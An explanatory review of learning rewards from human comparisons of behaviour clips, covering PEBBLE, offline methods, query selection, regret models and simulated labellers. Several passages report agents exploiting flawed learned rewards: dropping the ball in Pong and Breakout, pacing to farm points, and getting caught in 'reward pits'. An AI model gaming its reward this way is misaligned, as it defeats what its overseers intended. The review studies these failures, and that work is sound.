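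In the main loop, the agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the annotator judges new clips, and then the reward model trains. This repeats 500 times. The full schedule uses 6,800 labels, about nine hours of work at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. They used a single reward model because an ensemble had slowed training and had been no better than random choice at selecting clips to judge.

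They also switched to Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the future reward that would follow each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In situations the expert faced, an extra term in the loss keeps the estimates for the expert's actions higher than those for the alternatives. Q-learning can reuse old experience, which the agent stores in a replay buffer. Their buffer held no rewards, so the current reward model rated each batch of old steps when the algorithm drew it.

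Most of these experiments used a synthetic labeller, and success meant a high game score. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. The automatic labels helped in those two games and in Hero, where exploration is also difficult.

Both uses of demonstrations assume that the expert plays well. The most productive strategy in Breakout is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. The demonstrator never did this, and automatic labels that preferred the demonstrator's clips lowered the agent's score. In Enduro, the agent could easily outplay the demonstrator, so imitation held it back.

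### Exploration first

Demonstrations are often hard to get, for the same reasons that make comparisons attractive. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found another way to avoid wasting the first questions. Before anyone gives a label, their agent spends a period exploring, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

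Before rescaling, a state earns 2.3 more points if its neighbour is ten times as far away. A robot trained on this reward learns to move its body into many different positions. The first clips the person compares therefore show varied, coherent movement instead of the twitching of an untrained policy. This phase takes simulator time but no human time.

After that, the agent alternates between collecting answers and training. It uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that, like Q-learning, learns from a replay buffer and so needs less new experience than the policy-gradient methods of 2017. But the rewards stored in the buffer become outdated when the reward model changes. A step might have received +2 from an early reward model, while a nearly identical step receives −1 from the current one. An agent that trains on both will get a value estimate that fits neither reward. PEBBLE therefore recalculates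 the reward of every step in the buffer after each update of the reward model. The fresh ratings in the Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues serve the same purpose.

Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. A more recent way to reduce the number of labels needed is to start from a rough reward based on prior knowledge and use comparisons only to learn a correction to it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that this approach needed substantially fewer labels on simulated robot tasks.

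### Training from a fixed dataset

In much recent work the agent doesn't act at all during training. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe the usual arrangement. The researcher has a fixed set of recorded behaviour without rewards, along with preference labels for some pairs of clips. A reward model trains on the labels and then rates every recorded step. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from recordings, then uses those ratings to train a policy.

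The reward model has changed little. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still calls the per-step network of Christiano and colleagues the standard design. In offline training, however, the person never sees what the new policy does, so she can't correct a reward model that rates its behaviour wrongly. The policy also can't learn by trying new actions, so offline algorithms keep it close to the recorded ones, and the quality of the recordings limits how well it can perform.

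A typical number of labelled pairs in this setting is 2,000 per task. Yang and colleagues use this number as their standard, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects as many for each of its three Meta-World training tasks. Several recent methods aim to work with far fewer.

Yang and colleagues use no separate reward model and learn most of what they need from the unlabelled recordings. Before using any comparisons, they train a network to predict which states each course of action leads to. This network comes with a family of policies, each selected by a list of a few hundred numbers. They then need the comparisons only to find a suitable list, which they move towards the preferred clips and away from the rejected ones while also fine-tuning the network.

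With 2,000 synthetic labels, this method reached an average return of 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best of five other offline methods. In a separate test on the same robot, cutting the labels to 200 lowered performance by about 10%. But the comparisons can't make up for gaps in the recordings. In a task where a point must move to one of four corners, the method averaged 927 for the top left and 6 for the bottom right, which the recordings rarely covered.

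Human labels have so far given similar results to synthetic ones in this setting. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human labels across seven datasets. Scores for opening a door or a drawer were about the same with either. The largest drop was on a walking robot, from 108 with synthetic labels to 91 with human ones.

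That drop may be weak evidence about the learned reward, because the walking data come from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid D4RL in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, citing earlier work in which policies trained on it earned high returns even with incorrect rewards.

#### Nearly flat rewards

Gao and colleagues also found that, on a task where a robot arm closes a box, a standard reward model gave almost the same reward at every step of a clip, while the benchmark reward varied a good deal. This happens because the loss depends only on each clip's total reward. Suppose two clips have 50 steps each, and every step of the preferred clip gets 0.1 points more than every step of the other. The totals differ by 5 points, which already gives the preferred clip a predicted probability of 99.3%.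 The label then has almost no further effect on training, even though the model hasn't learned which steps mattered.

Their remedy is to use one demonstration as a guide. For each step of a labelled clip, the algorithm finds the most similar step in the demonstration, and the closer the match, the more that step counts towards the clip's total. With 100 labels and one demonstration from a trained policy, the agent closed the box in 47% of attempts, compared with 2% for the standard reward model. Across eight Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 62% with the demonstration and 45% with the standard model. Doubling the labels to 200 raised the average with the demonstration to 69% but did not improve the standard model's, which was 42%. Results varied widely between training runs, and the method was best on six of the eight tasks.

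### Learning a policy without a reward model

Per-step rewards are hard to recover, but a policy can be trained without them. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The method assumes that someone comparing clips judges how good the agent's decisions were, not how much reward it collected. It measures a decision by its advantage, A\*(s, a), which is how action a in state s compares with what the best policy would do. The sum of advantages then replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.

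The next step uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. If α is the weight on that bonus, the best policy satisfies

π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α), and therefore A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

So the advantage of an action is just the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, times a constant. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula, and leaving out the discount factor, gives

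P(A preferred to B) = exp(α Σ log π over clip A) / [exp(α Σ log π over clip A) + exp(α Σ log π over clip B)]

The policy is the only remaining unknown. Suppose α is 1, each clip has two steps, and the current policy gives each action in clip A a probability of 0.5 and each action in clip B a probability of 0.25. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so clip A scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and clip B scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 80%. Training adjusts the policy to make the person's actual answers more probable, without using a reward model or reinforcement learning.

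On Meta-World tasks with camera images, Hejna and colleagues' method matched earlier methods that use reinforcement learning, but trained 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks.

The method is weaker when the dataset is limited. A policy that gives the actions in clip A a probability of 0.05 and those in clip B 0.025 also predicts an 80% preference for A. It fits the answer just as well, but puts most of its probability on other actions, which may not appear in any recording. The method therefore needs another way to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, such as first training it to imitate the recordings.

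Giving up the reward model has other drawbacks. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a separate reward model can be tested before any agent trains on it, and that it lets the agent learn from experience nobody has labelled.

### Keeping clips whole

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep a separate model but change how the policy uses it. They argue that the usual methods train a model to predict totals over clips and then ask it about single steps, which the labels never pinned down. Their method fits an advantage function to the comparisons in the usual way but only ever uses its total for a clip. The policy then imitates the recorded actions in every clip, with a weight of

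exp(clip's total advantage / λ)

A clip with a total of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as a clip with a total of 0 when λ is 1, but only 1.2 times as much when λ is 10, so at 10 the policy imitates good and bad clips almost equally. If λ is very small, a few clips get nearly all the weight. The algorithm sets λ so that the effective size of the weighted data is a chosen share of all the clips, which is 10% on the Meta-World tasks.

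Taranovic and colleagues compared methods on ten Meta-World tasks, with these average success rates:

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recorded actions, ignoring the labels | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 43% | 68% |
| Per-step advantages with a standard offline algorithm | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer, which rates steps in the context of the clip | 50% | 74% |
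| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

With 50 labels, no method gained much over plain imitation, and Contrastive Preference Learning did worse. The differences were clearer with 500 labels. PAWS seems to benefit from keeping the clips whole, because its result fell from 78% to 67% when it weighted single steps instead.

The experiment suited the method in two ways. A program labeled the clips by comparing how probable their actions were under an expert policy, a rule close to the preference model that PAWS assumes. Each recording also came from one of four policies of different skill, so the actions within a clip were of roughly similar quality. PAWS gives every step in a clip the same weight, and Taranovic and colleagues expect it to work less well on clips that mix good and bad actions.

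They also ran a small test in which ten people, none of them authors, each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks. PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. On pressing a button, the success rates of PAWS and the Preference Transformer were within two percentage points of each other, less than the uncertainty in either figure.

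## Which pairs of clips should a person be asked to compare?

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one person's comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour. A choice between two clips can carry at most one bit, and a random pair often yields far less. Late in training, both clips may show much the same gallop, so the person's choice is nearly random. Or one robot may be running while the other lies on its back, and the reward model could have predicted the person's choice. Researchers therefore use selection rules to score many candidate pairs and show the person only the best ones.

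### Volume removal and information gain

With a linear reward, the algorithm already keeps a probability distribution over the feature weights, so before asking a question, it can calculate how each possible answer would change that distribution. In the earlier example of the simulated car, the features are progress and jerkiness. Suppose only two sets of weights are still plausible, (1, −1) and (1, −3), and they are equally probable. The remaining question is whether the person dislikes jerkiness a little or a lot.

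Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the weights. If p is the chance that she picks clip A, the uncertainty about her choice, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that the gain equals the difference between two such uncertainties:

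information gain = H(average of p over the candidate weights) − average of H(p) over the candidate weights

A pair of clips is better to ask about when the algorithm can't confidently predict which one the person will choose, but the person finds the choice easy.

Suppose clip A has 6 more units of progress than clip B and 3 more units of jerkiness. Under the weights (1, −1), A leads by 3 points and she picks it 95% of the time. Under (1, −3), A trails by 3 points and she picks it 5% of the time. The algorithm assigns each answer a probability of 50%, so its uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. She would be fairly sure of her answer under either set of weights, with an uncertainty of 0.28 bits. The gain is therefore 0.72 bits.

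Volume removal is an older rule that uses the same distribution. In the Bayesian update, each answer lowers the candidates' total probability before rescaling restores it to one. If she picks A, the total falls to P(A), her chance of picking A averaged over the candidates. Volume removal chooses the pair with the largest expected fall:

volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

The table applies both rules to four pairs:

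| Pair | A minus B (progress, jerkiness) | Chance of picking A under each set of weights | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trade-off | (6, 3) | 95% or 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| Tiny trade-off | (0.2, 0.1) | 52.5% or 47.5% | 0.50 | 0.002 bits |
| Identical clips | (0, 0) | 50% or 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| A plainly better | (6, 0) | 99.8% or 99.8% | 0.005 | 0 |

Both rules reject the pair with an obvious answer, but volume removal can't distinguish between the other three. With identical clips, either answer halves the probability of every candidate. That counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores the original distribution. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher on volume removal than a set of identical clips. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies, such as the 2017 driving study, because the search for the best pair usually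 got stuck on another pair that happened to be informative.

Even when the clips differ, volume removal can produce questions that nobody could answer well. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that could move at any speed up to 10 metres per second. To split the possibilities in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

They compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, using synthetic labellers with 100 random sets of hidden weights and errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Information gain needed fewer questions to find the weights on every task. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. They then tested the rules on people. Fifteen judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 judged a robot with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each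 rule in a shuffled order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier and, in the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour produced from their answers to those questions.

The same calculation can be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, for example for the person's time, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the clear trade-off in the table is worth asking about and the tiny one isn't. Stopping then is optimal under their assumptions, because the information from different answers overlaps and no later question can be expected to gain more than the best one available now.

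Information gain still depends on the choice model being right about which questions people find easy. It can also select questions about things that don't affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that both rules aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. But weights of (1, −1) and (4, −4) produce the same best driving. If these were the only two candidates, a pair in which A has one more unit of progress would still provide 0.11 bits of information, all of it about how consistently the person chooses.

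### Choosing several pairs at once

Selecting one question at a time makes the person wait while the algorithm updates its distribution and searches for the next pair. Palan and colleagues needed 45 seconds per question for their robot arm, and at that rate 15 comparisons involve about 11 minutes of waiting. In batch selection, the algorithm picks a set of pairs, collects the answers, and updates once. The person can work through the set without pauses, or several people can share it.

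Asking questions in batches saves more time when each update includes training a policy. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot in rounds of ten questions. Each round took 12 to 13 minutes of policy training, while they estimated that a person would need about 70 seconds to answer the ten questions. Training a new policy after every answer would have taken about two hours for the same ten answers.

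The disadvantage is that the algorithm chooses the whole batch before receiving any answers. The ten highest-scoring pairs may all present the same trade-off between progress and jerkiness, so a batch method also has to choose pairs that differ from one another. Bıyık and colleagues note that the batch methods developed for volume removal also work with information gain.

### Disagreement between reward networks

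A reward network has too many parameters to compute an exact probability distribution over them in practice, so Christiano and colleagues used their three reward models as a rough substitute. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each model to predict which clip the person would choose, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

If the three models give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the variance is about 0.11. If all three give it 50%, or all three give it 95%, the variance is zero. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement therefore resembles choosing them by information gain, since both methods avoid pairs that every model rates near 50% as well as pairs with an obvious winner.

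Choosing pairs by disagreement gave mixed results. When Christiano and colleagues tested it with synthetic labels, agents did worse on some tasks than with random selection. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested estimating how valuable the information from each answer would be instead. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random selection for their Atari agents after finding that disagreement had no advantage.

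One possible reason is that the networks are too similar. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained several agents to move around a flat area, each with its own reward network from an ensemble. The networks should have represented different guesses about what the labeller wanted, but they learned nearly the same rewards, and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. Networks trained on much the same answers can all be wrong about a behaviour in the same way, and measuring their disagreement won't reveal the error.

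### Pairs that match the current policy

Choosing pairs by disagreement can also direct questions to behaviour that no longer matters. Suppose a cheetah robot spent its first hour falling over in unusual ways, and those clips are still in the replay buffer. If the reward models disagree about which fall was better, the rule sends those pairs to the person. Her answers help the reward models rank falls, but the current policy gallops, so improving it requires reward models that can rank gallops.

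*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes existing selection rules' poor use of feedback to a mismatch between the clips they choose and the current policy's behavior. The study tested random selection and ensemble disagreement with PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues that explores before collecting labels. Both rules often picked clips unlike anything the current policy did. The paper proposes choosing from the clips that the agent has collected most recently.

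Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called PoLiCER in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It treats a clip as suitable for comparison if the current policy would be likely to behave that way, however old the clip is. They found that this rule can focus the feedback too narrowly on the policy's current behaviour, so that the reward model overfits to early answers and the agent overestimates how much reward it will get. PoLiCER therefore resets both the reward model and the network that estimates future reward when that network's outputs suggest a problem. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

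In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) focus more on what the policy might usefully do next than on what it does now. They search the whole replay buffer for pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. This would skip clips of the cheetah falling, because their predicted reward is low, but could include an old clip of a promising gait.

Uncertainty also affects which clips the agent produces. The UBP2 agent learns to predict how the robot will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It scores each plan by its expected reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's response and the value of the final state. Once the labelling budget runs out, the agent stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy. With labels computed from the benchmark reward, it succeeded earlier than the comparison methods on most of the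 Meta-World tasks tested. UBP2 changes both how the agent explores and how it picks pairs to compare, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

Two clips from the current policy may be hard to tell apart. Driss and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the current reward keeps producing similar clips, which makes people's answers less reliable and less informative. The agent may also never try the behaviour that would show the reward to be wrong. In their navigation task, the goal is in the top right corner, but at one stage the reward model has learned only that higher positions are better. A single agent then generates paths with only moderate variety.

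Their method, PB², trains several policies on one shared reward model. One policy, the anchor, pursues only the learned reward. The others receive

learned reward + λ log q

where q is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to the correct policy when it sees a state that this policy visited. If the discriminator is 90% sure, the logarithm is −0.1. If it is only 25% sure, the logarithm is −1.4, so each policy earns more by going where the others don't. The parameter λ sets the size of this bonus. A policy receives it only while its return stays above a set fraction of the anchor's, which prevents the policies from being different merely by being bad. The person compares clips from different policies.

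Driss and colleagues tested PB² on movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on navigation with very few labels. A program supplied all the labels. It followed B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for preference-based learning, and answered inconsistently when two clips had similar returns. These inconsistencies made earlier methods perform substantially worse, while PB² was considerably more robust to them. Showing distinct clips should help most when the labeller answers this way, so the benefit with human labellers may depend on whether they do too.

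Kadokawa and colleagues checked this with five people before testing DAPPER. The participants watched pairs of clips of the four-legged robot and judged which was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. Each answered the same 105 questions, with "Can't decide" as an option. When the two clips were about equally far from the reference, people could not decide on around 60% of pairs. Once the difference in distance exceeded 0.4 on a normalised scale, everyone could always decide. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even for the smallest differences.

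The researchers then built a synthetic labeller that gives no preference when the gap is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. DAPPER learns from these cases to predict which pairs the labeller can judge. After every ten questions, it trains a new policy from scratch, using the learned reward plus a bonus for being easy to judge against earlier policies. It then compares the new policy with the old ones.

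With the strictest threshold, the standard method of taking both clips from one policy failed to reach the target posture within 2,000 questions. DAPPER succeeded, and removing the bonus more than tripled the number of questions it needed. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many questions as earlier approaches, though a person must still answer hundreds. Even with the retraining, DAPPER took about half the total time of the fastest version of the standard method.

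Easy questions explain only part of this improvement. DAPPER also did better than the standard method when the threshold was zero and the labeller could judge every pair, apparently because starting each policy from scratch produced more varied behaviour. Too much emphasis on ease made learning slower. A pair can be easy because its answer is already obvious, as in the last row of the table above. The labeller also suited the method, since it judged a few hand-designed features that the reward model received as input.

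DAPPER kept its advantage with a less reliable labeller. When the vision-language model GPT-5 judged frames from the clips, it left 24% of DAPPER's pairs undecided, compared with 47% of the standard method's. The choices it did make were 85% accurate for DAPPER's pairs and 62% accurate for the standard method's. With up to 1,000 questions, DAPPER reached the target posture, while the standard method learned almost nothing.

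### Clip length and answer options

Clip length also affects how easy a comparison is. Suppose one gait earns 0.1 points more per step than another. Over 15 steps, it leads by 1.5 points, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will choose it 82% of the time. Over 60 steps, the lead grows to 6 points and the predicted rate to 99.8%. This helps explain why Christiano and colleagues got more from each answer when the clips were longer, but less from each frame.

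Christiano and colleagues chose clips of 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues kept the Atari length, but it may not suit every game. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, and they suspected that short clips of that game were too confusing to judge.

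Some pairs will have no clear winner however carefully an algorithm picks them, so the person needs a way to say so. In the 2017 study, people could click "tie" if the clips looked about equally good, or "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was happening. In the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task, for example, two pendulums that have both fallen over are a tie, but a person may be unable to judge a pendulum that is off the side of the screen.

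The system trains on ties but discards "can't tell" answers, so the difference between them matters. If a person clicked "tie" when the pendulum was visible in only one clip, the reward model would learn to rate the two clips equally. Synthetic labellers on Atari produce many ties because both clips may contain no scoring. Christiano and colleagues considered these ties informative as long as they were not too common.

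Bıyık and colleagues instead treat "about equal" as a third answer with its own probability. Their model adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person reliably notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − lead of A over B))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the lead reversed. When δ is 1, a person calls two equally good clips equal 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time. If A leads by 3 points, she calls the clips equal only 10% of the time. An "about equal" answer is therefore evidence that the gap is small. In simulations, offering this option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, learning was slower on three of the four tasks and barely changed on the fourth.

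DAPPER uses a single answer, "Can't decide", for both real ties and confusion. It keeps these answers out of the reward model and uses them only to learn which pairs to avoid. This protects the reward model from confused answers, but it also discards useful information from real ties, such as that two different ways of walking are equally good.

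## What are people judging when they prefer one clip?

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person compares the total reward in two clips and prefers the larger total, apart from random error. This is called the partial-return model, because the reward in a clip is only part of the return from a whole episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate a problem with it using two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within either clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

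### Collected reward and regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a quantity they call regret. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s, which is the highest return that an agent can expect to collect from there on. If R is the reward collected in the clip and nothing in the environment happens by chance, then

regret = V\*(first state) − [R + V\*(last state)]

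The part in brackets is the best return still possible after the behaviour in the clip, so regret measures what that behaviour cost. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero. The regret model uses the same logistic curve as before:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Suppose a delivery van is in a corridor, five cells from its goal. Each move costs one point and the episode ends at the goal, so the best possible return is −5. Here are three clips of two moves each:

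| Clip | Distance from the goal | Reward in the clip | Best return from the last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | 5 to 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| One move towards it, one back | 5 to 5 | −2 | −5 | 2 |
| Two moves away from it | 5 to 7 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The reward is the same in all three clips, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose at random. The regret model predicts that they will prefer driving towards the goal over driving away from it 98% of the time.

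The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, again assuming that nothing happens by chance. They differ when clips are cut from the middle of an episode, as in most methods since 2017. Regret also takes the starting position into account, so a clip gets no credit for beginning next to the goal.

Reward and regret also differ when chance affects the outcome. Someone who wins the lottery has collected a large reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision because tickets lose money on average. The full definition of regret therefore compares the expected return of each action with that of the best action available, ignoring luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how researchers train and question them.

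### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts one point on ordinary road and two on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is usually hard to find.

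The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants learned the rewards as amounts of money, drove the van on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers discarded data from anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Because everyone had learned the same reward, the researchers could calculate the reward and regret of each clip. They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted the answers. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, the partial-return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person actually gave. The regret model therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers with much confidence.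 Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people also tended to favour the clip that had improved the van's position more.

Knox and colleagues then learned a reward under each model and trained policies on it. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies usually collected slightly more reward. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. This comparison may understate the regret model's advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the answers only to help the partial-return model. Without those answers, the partial-return model's policies did worse than a random policy.

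The regret model is harder to use because regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which in turn depends on the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. Each change to the learned reward therefore changes the regret of every clip. Knox and colleagues approximated the best behaviour by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them for each candidate reward. This is manageable on a small grid with a linear reward, but much harder for a robot like Half-Cheetah. Contrastive Preference Learning, the method of Hejna and colleagues, avoids the problem by learning the policy directly.

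The participants also had an unusual advantage, because they knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map. A person comparing two gaits may have only a vague idea of the best gait the robot could manage, and can then judge regret only relative to that guess.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the success of methods that assume partial return needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, work out what these methods learn from such people. The explanation uses the optimal advantage function, the same quantity that Contrastive Preference Learning adds up over each clip:

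A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. In the corridor, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2 because the van is penalised for that move and for another to undo it.

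A clip's regret is the negative sum of its advantages, so the regret model is the partial-return model with advantages in place of rewards. Researchers fit a standard reward model to people's choices between clips. If people judge by regret, the model learns the optimal advantage function, and the researchers then train an agent on it as if it were a reward.

This usually does no harm. With exact advantages, the highest total reward an agent can get is zero, and it gets that by taking the best action at every step. The best policy is therefore the same as under the original reward. Advantages can even be easier to learn from. The original corridor reward is −1 for every move, so the agent discovers which way to go only by reaching the goal. With advantages as the reward, it gets −2 for its first wrong move. On 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues found that an agent learned faster from the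 learned advantages than from the original reward.

The trouble comes from errors in the learned function, especially in its overall level. Comparisons don't determine that level, so it may be too high or too low. If it is 1.5 points too high in the corridor, a move towards the goal earns 1.5 points and a move away loses only 0.5. Each trip forwards and back then earns a point, so the agent can collect more by pacing forever than by making the delivery. If the level is too low, every step loses points, and an agent that ought to keep going will try to end the episode.

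Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 very small grids by comparing training on the learned advantages with choosing the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which approach did better from whether the agent could gain reward by looping and whether the best policy ended the episode. All the labels came from a program that followed the regret model, so the experiment shows what would happen if people judged that way.

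Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest. Another partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the episode, with zero reward for each extra step, which helps determine the constant. If all episodes have the same length, as in Half-Cheetah, a constant error does no harm. But the error can also vary between states, and the agent may then linger where the learned function is too high.

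### What people rewarded in Atari games

In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, and nobody had taught them a formula for doing so. At their error rate of 5% to 10%, the 6,800 labels in a full experiment would include 340 to 680 mistakes.

Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to synthetic labels to test how much labelling errors mattered. Error rates like those of the contractors made little difference in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also missed small differences. In Qbert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the reward model trained on their answers could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a 25-step clip. Over 1,000 steps, the learned reward still followed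 the score well.

In most games, agents trained on human labels scored about as well as those trained on synthetic labels, and in Beamrider they scored better. They scored clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge, but in all three games the contractors who labeled the clips also favored something other than the score.

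In Pong and Breakout, the people comparing clips cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes dropped the ball, because play then restarted with an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

These preferences are reasonable if people were judging how well the agent was playing. A player who dies usually loses progress, and a player who misses the ball loses the rally, even if the on-screen score stays the same. The regret model would predict that people disfavor both. Ibarz and colleagues describe the preferences as attempts at reward shaping, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart using game scores alone. They also had only one run with human labels per game, so another contractor might have produced a different reward.

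#### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues had expected human labels to help most in games that require a lot of exploration. Annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but their labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

The pacing van suggests how this could happen. Suppose the labeller prefers clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give points for approaching it. The agent can then walk away and approach again to earn more points. The labeller might object to the tenth approach, but a 1.7-second clip doesn't show the previous nine. The learned reward also averaged zero over the labelled clips, so anything better than average earned points every time. With exact advantages, the approach would have earned zero and the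 walk back a negative reward, so the agent could not have gained by repeating the trip.

### What a clip cannot show

People can't judge repetition from a short clip, or anything without a visible effect from a video of any length. Motor torque is an example of the latter, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for it from their robot tasks. In two 1.5-second clips of Half-Cheetah, each 30 steps long, the robot might run at the same speed but use full torque in all six motors in one clip and half torque in the other. The torque penalty would be 18 points for the first clip and 4.5 for the second. A synthetic labeller that uses the full benchmark reward would always choose the second clip, but a person may see two equally good runs and call a tie.

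An agent trained on her answers would get little reward for saving torque, and it would score worse on the original benchmark even if the reward model had learned her preferences perfectly. Removing the penalty made the comparison with synthetic labels fairer. But someone building a real robot may well care about energy and motor wear, and would have to display the torque next to the clip or write that part of the reward by hand.

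### Simulated human errors

Some researchers make synthetic labellers less perfect so that tests with them are more realistic. The B-Pref benchmark, by Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel, has labellers with several kinds of fault:

- A random labeller chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- A short-sighted labeller gives more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step ten places before the end counts only 35% as much as the last step.
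- A mistaken labeller gives the opposite answer at a fixed rate, such as 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is.
- A skipping labeller declines to answer when neither clip contains enough reward to be worth comparing.

B-Pref also has a labeller that calls a tie when the totals are close.

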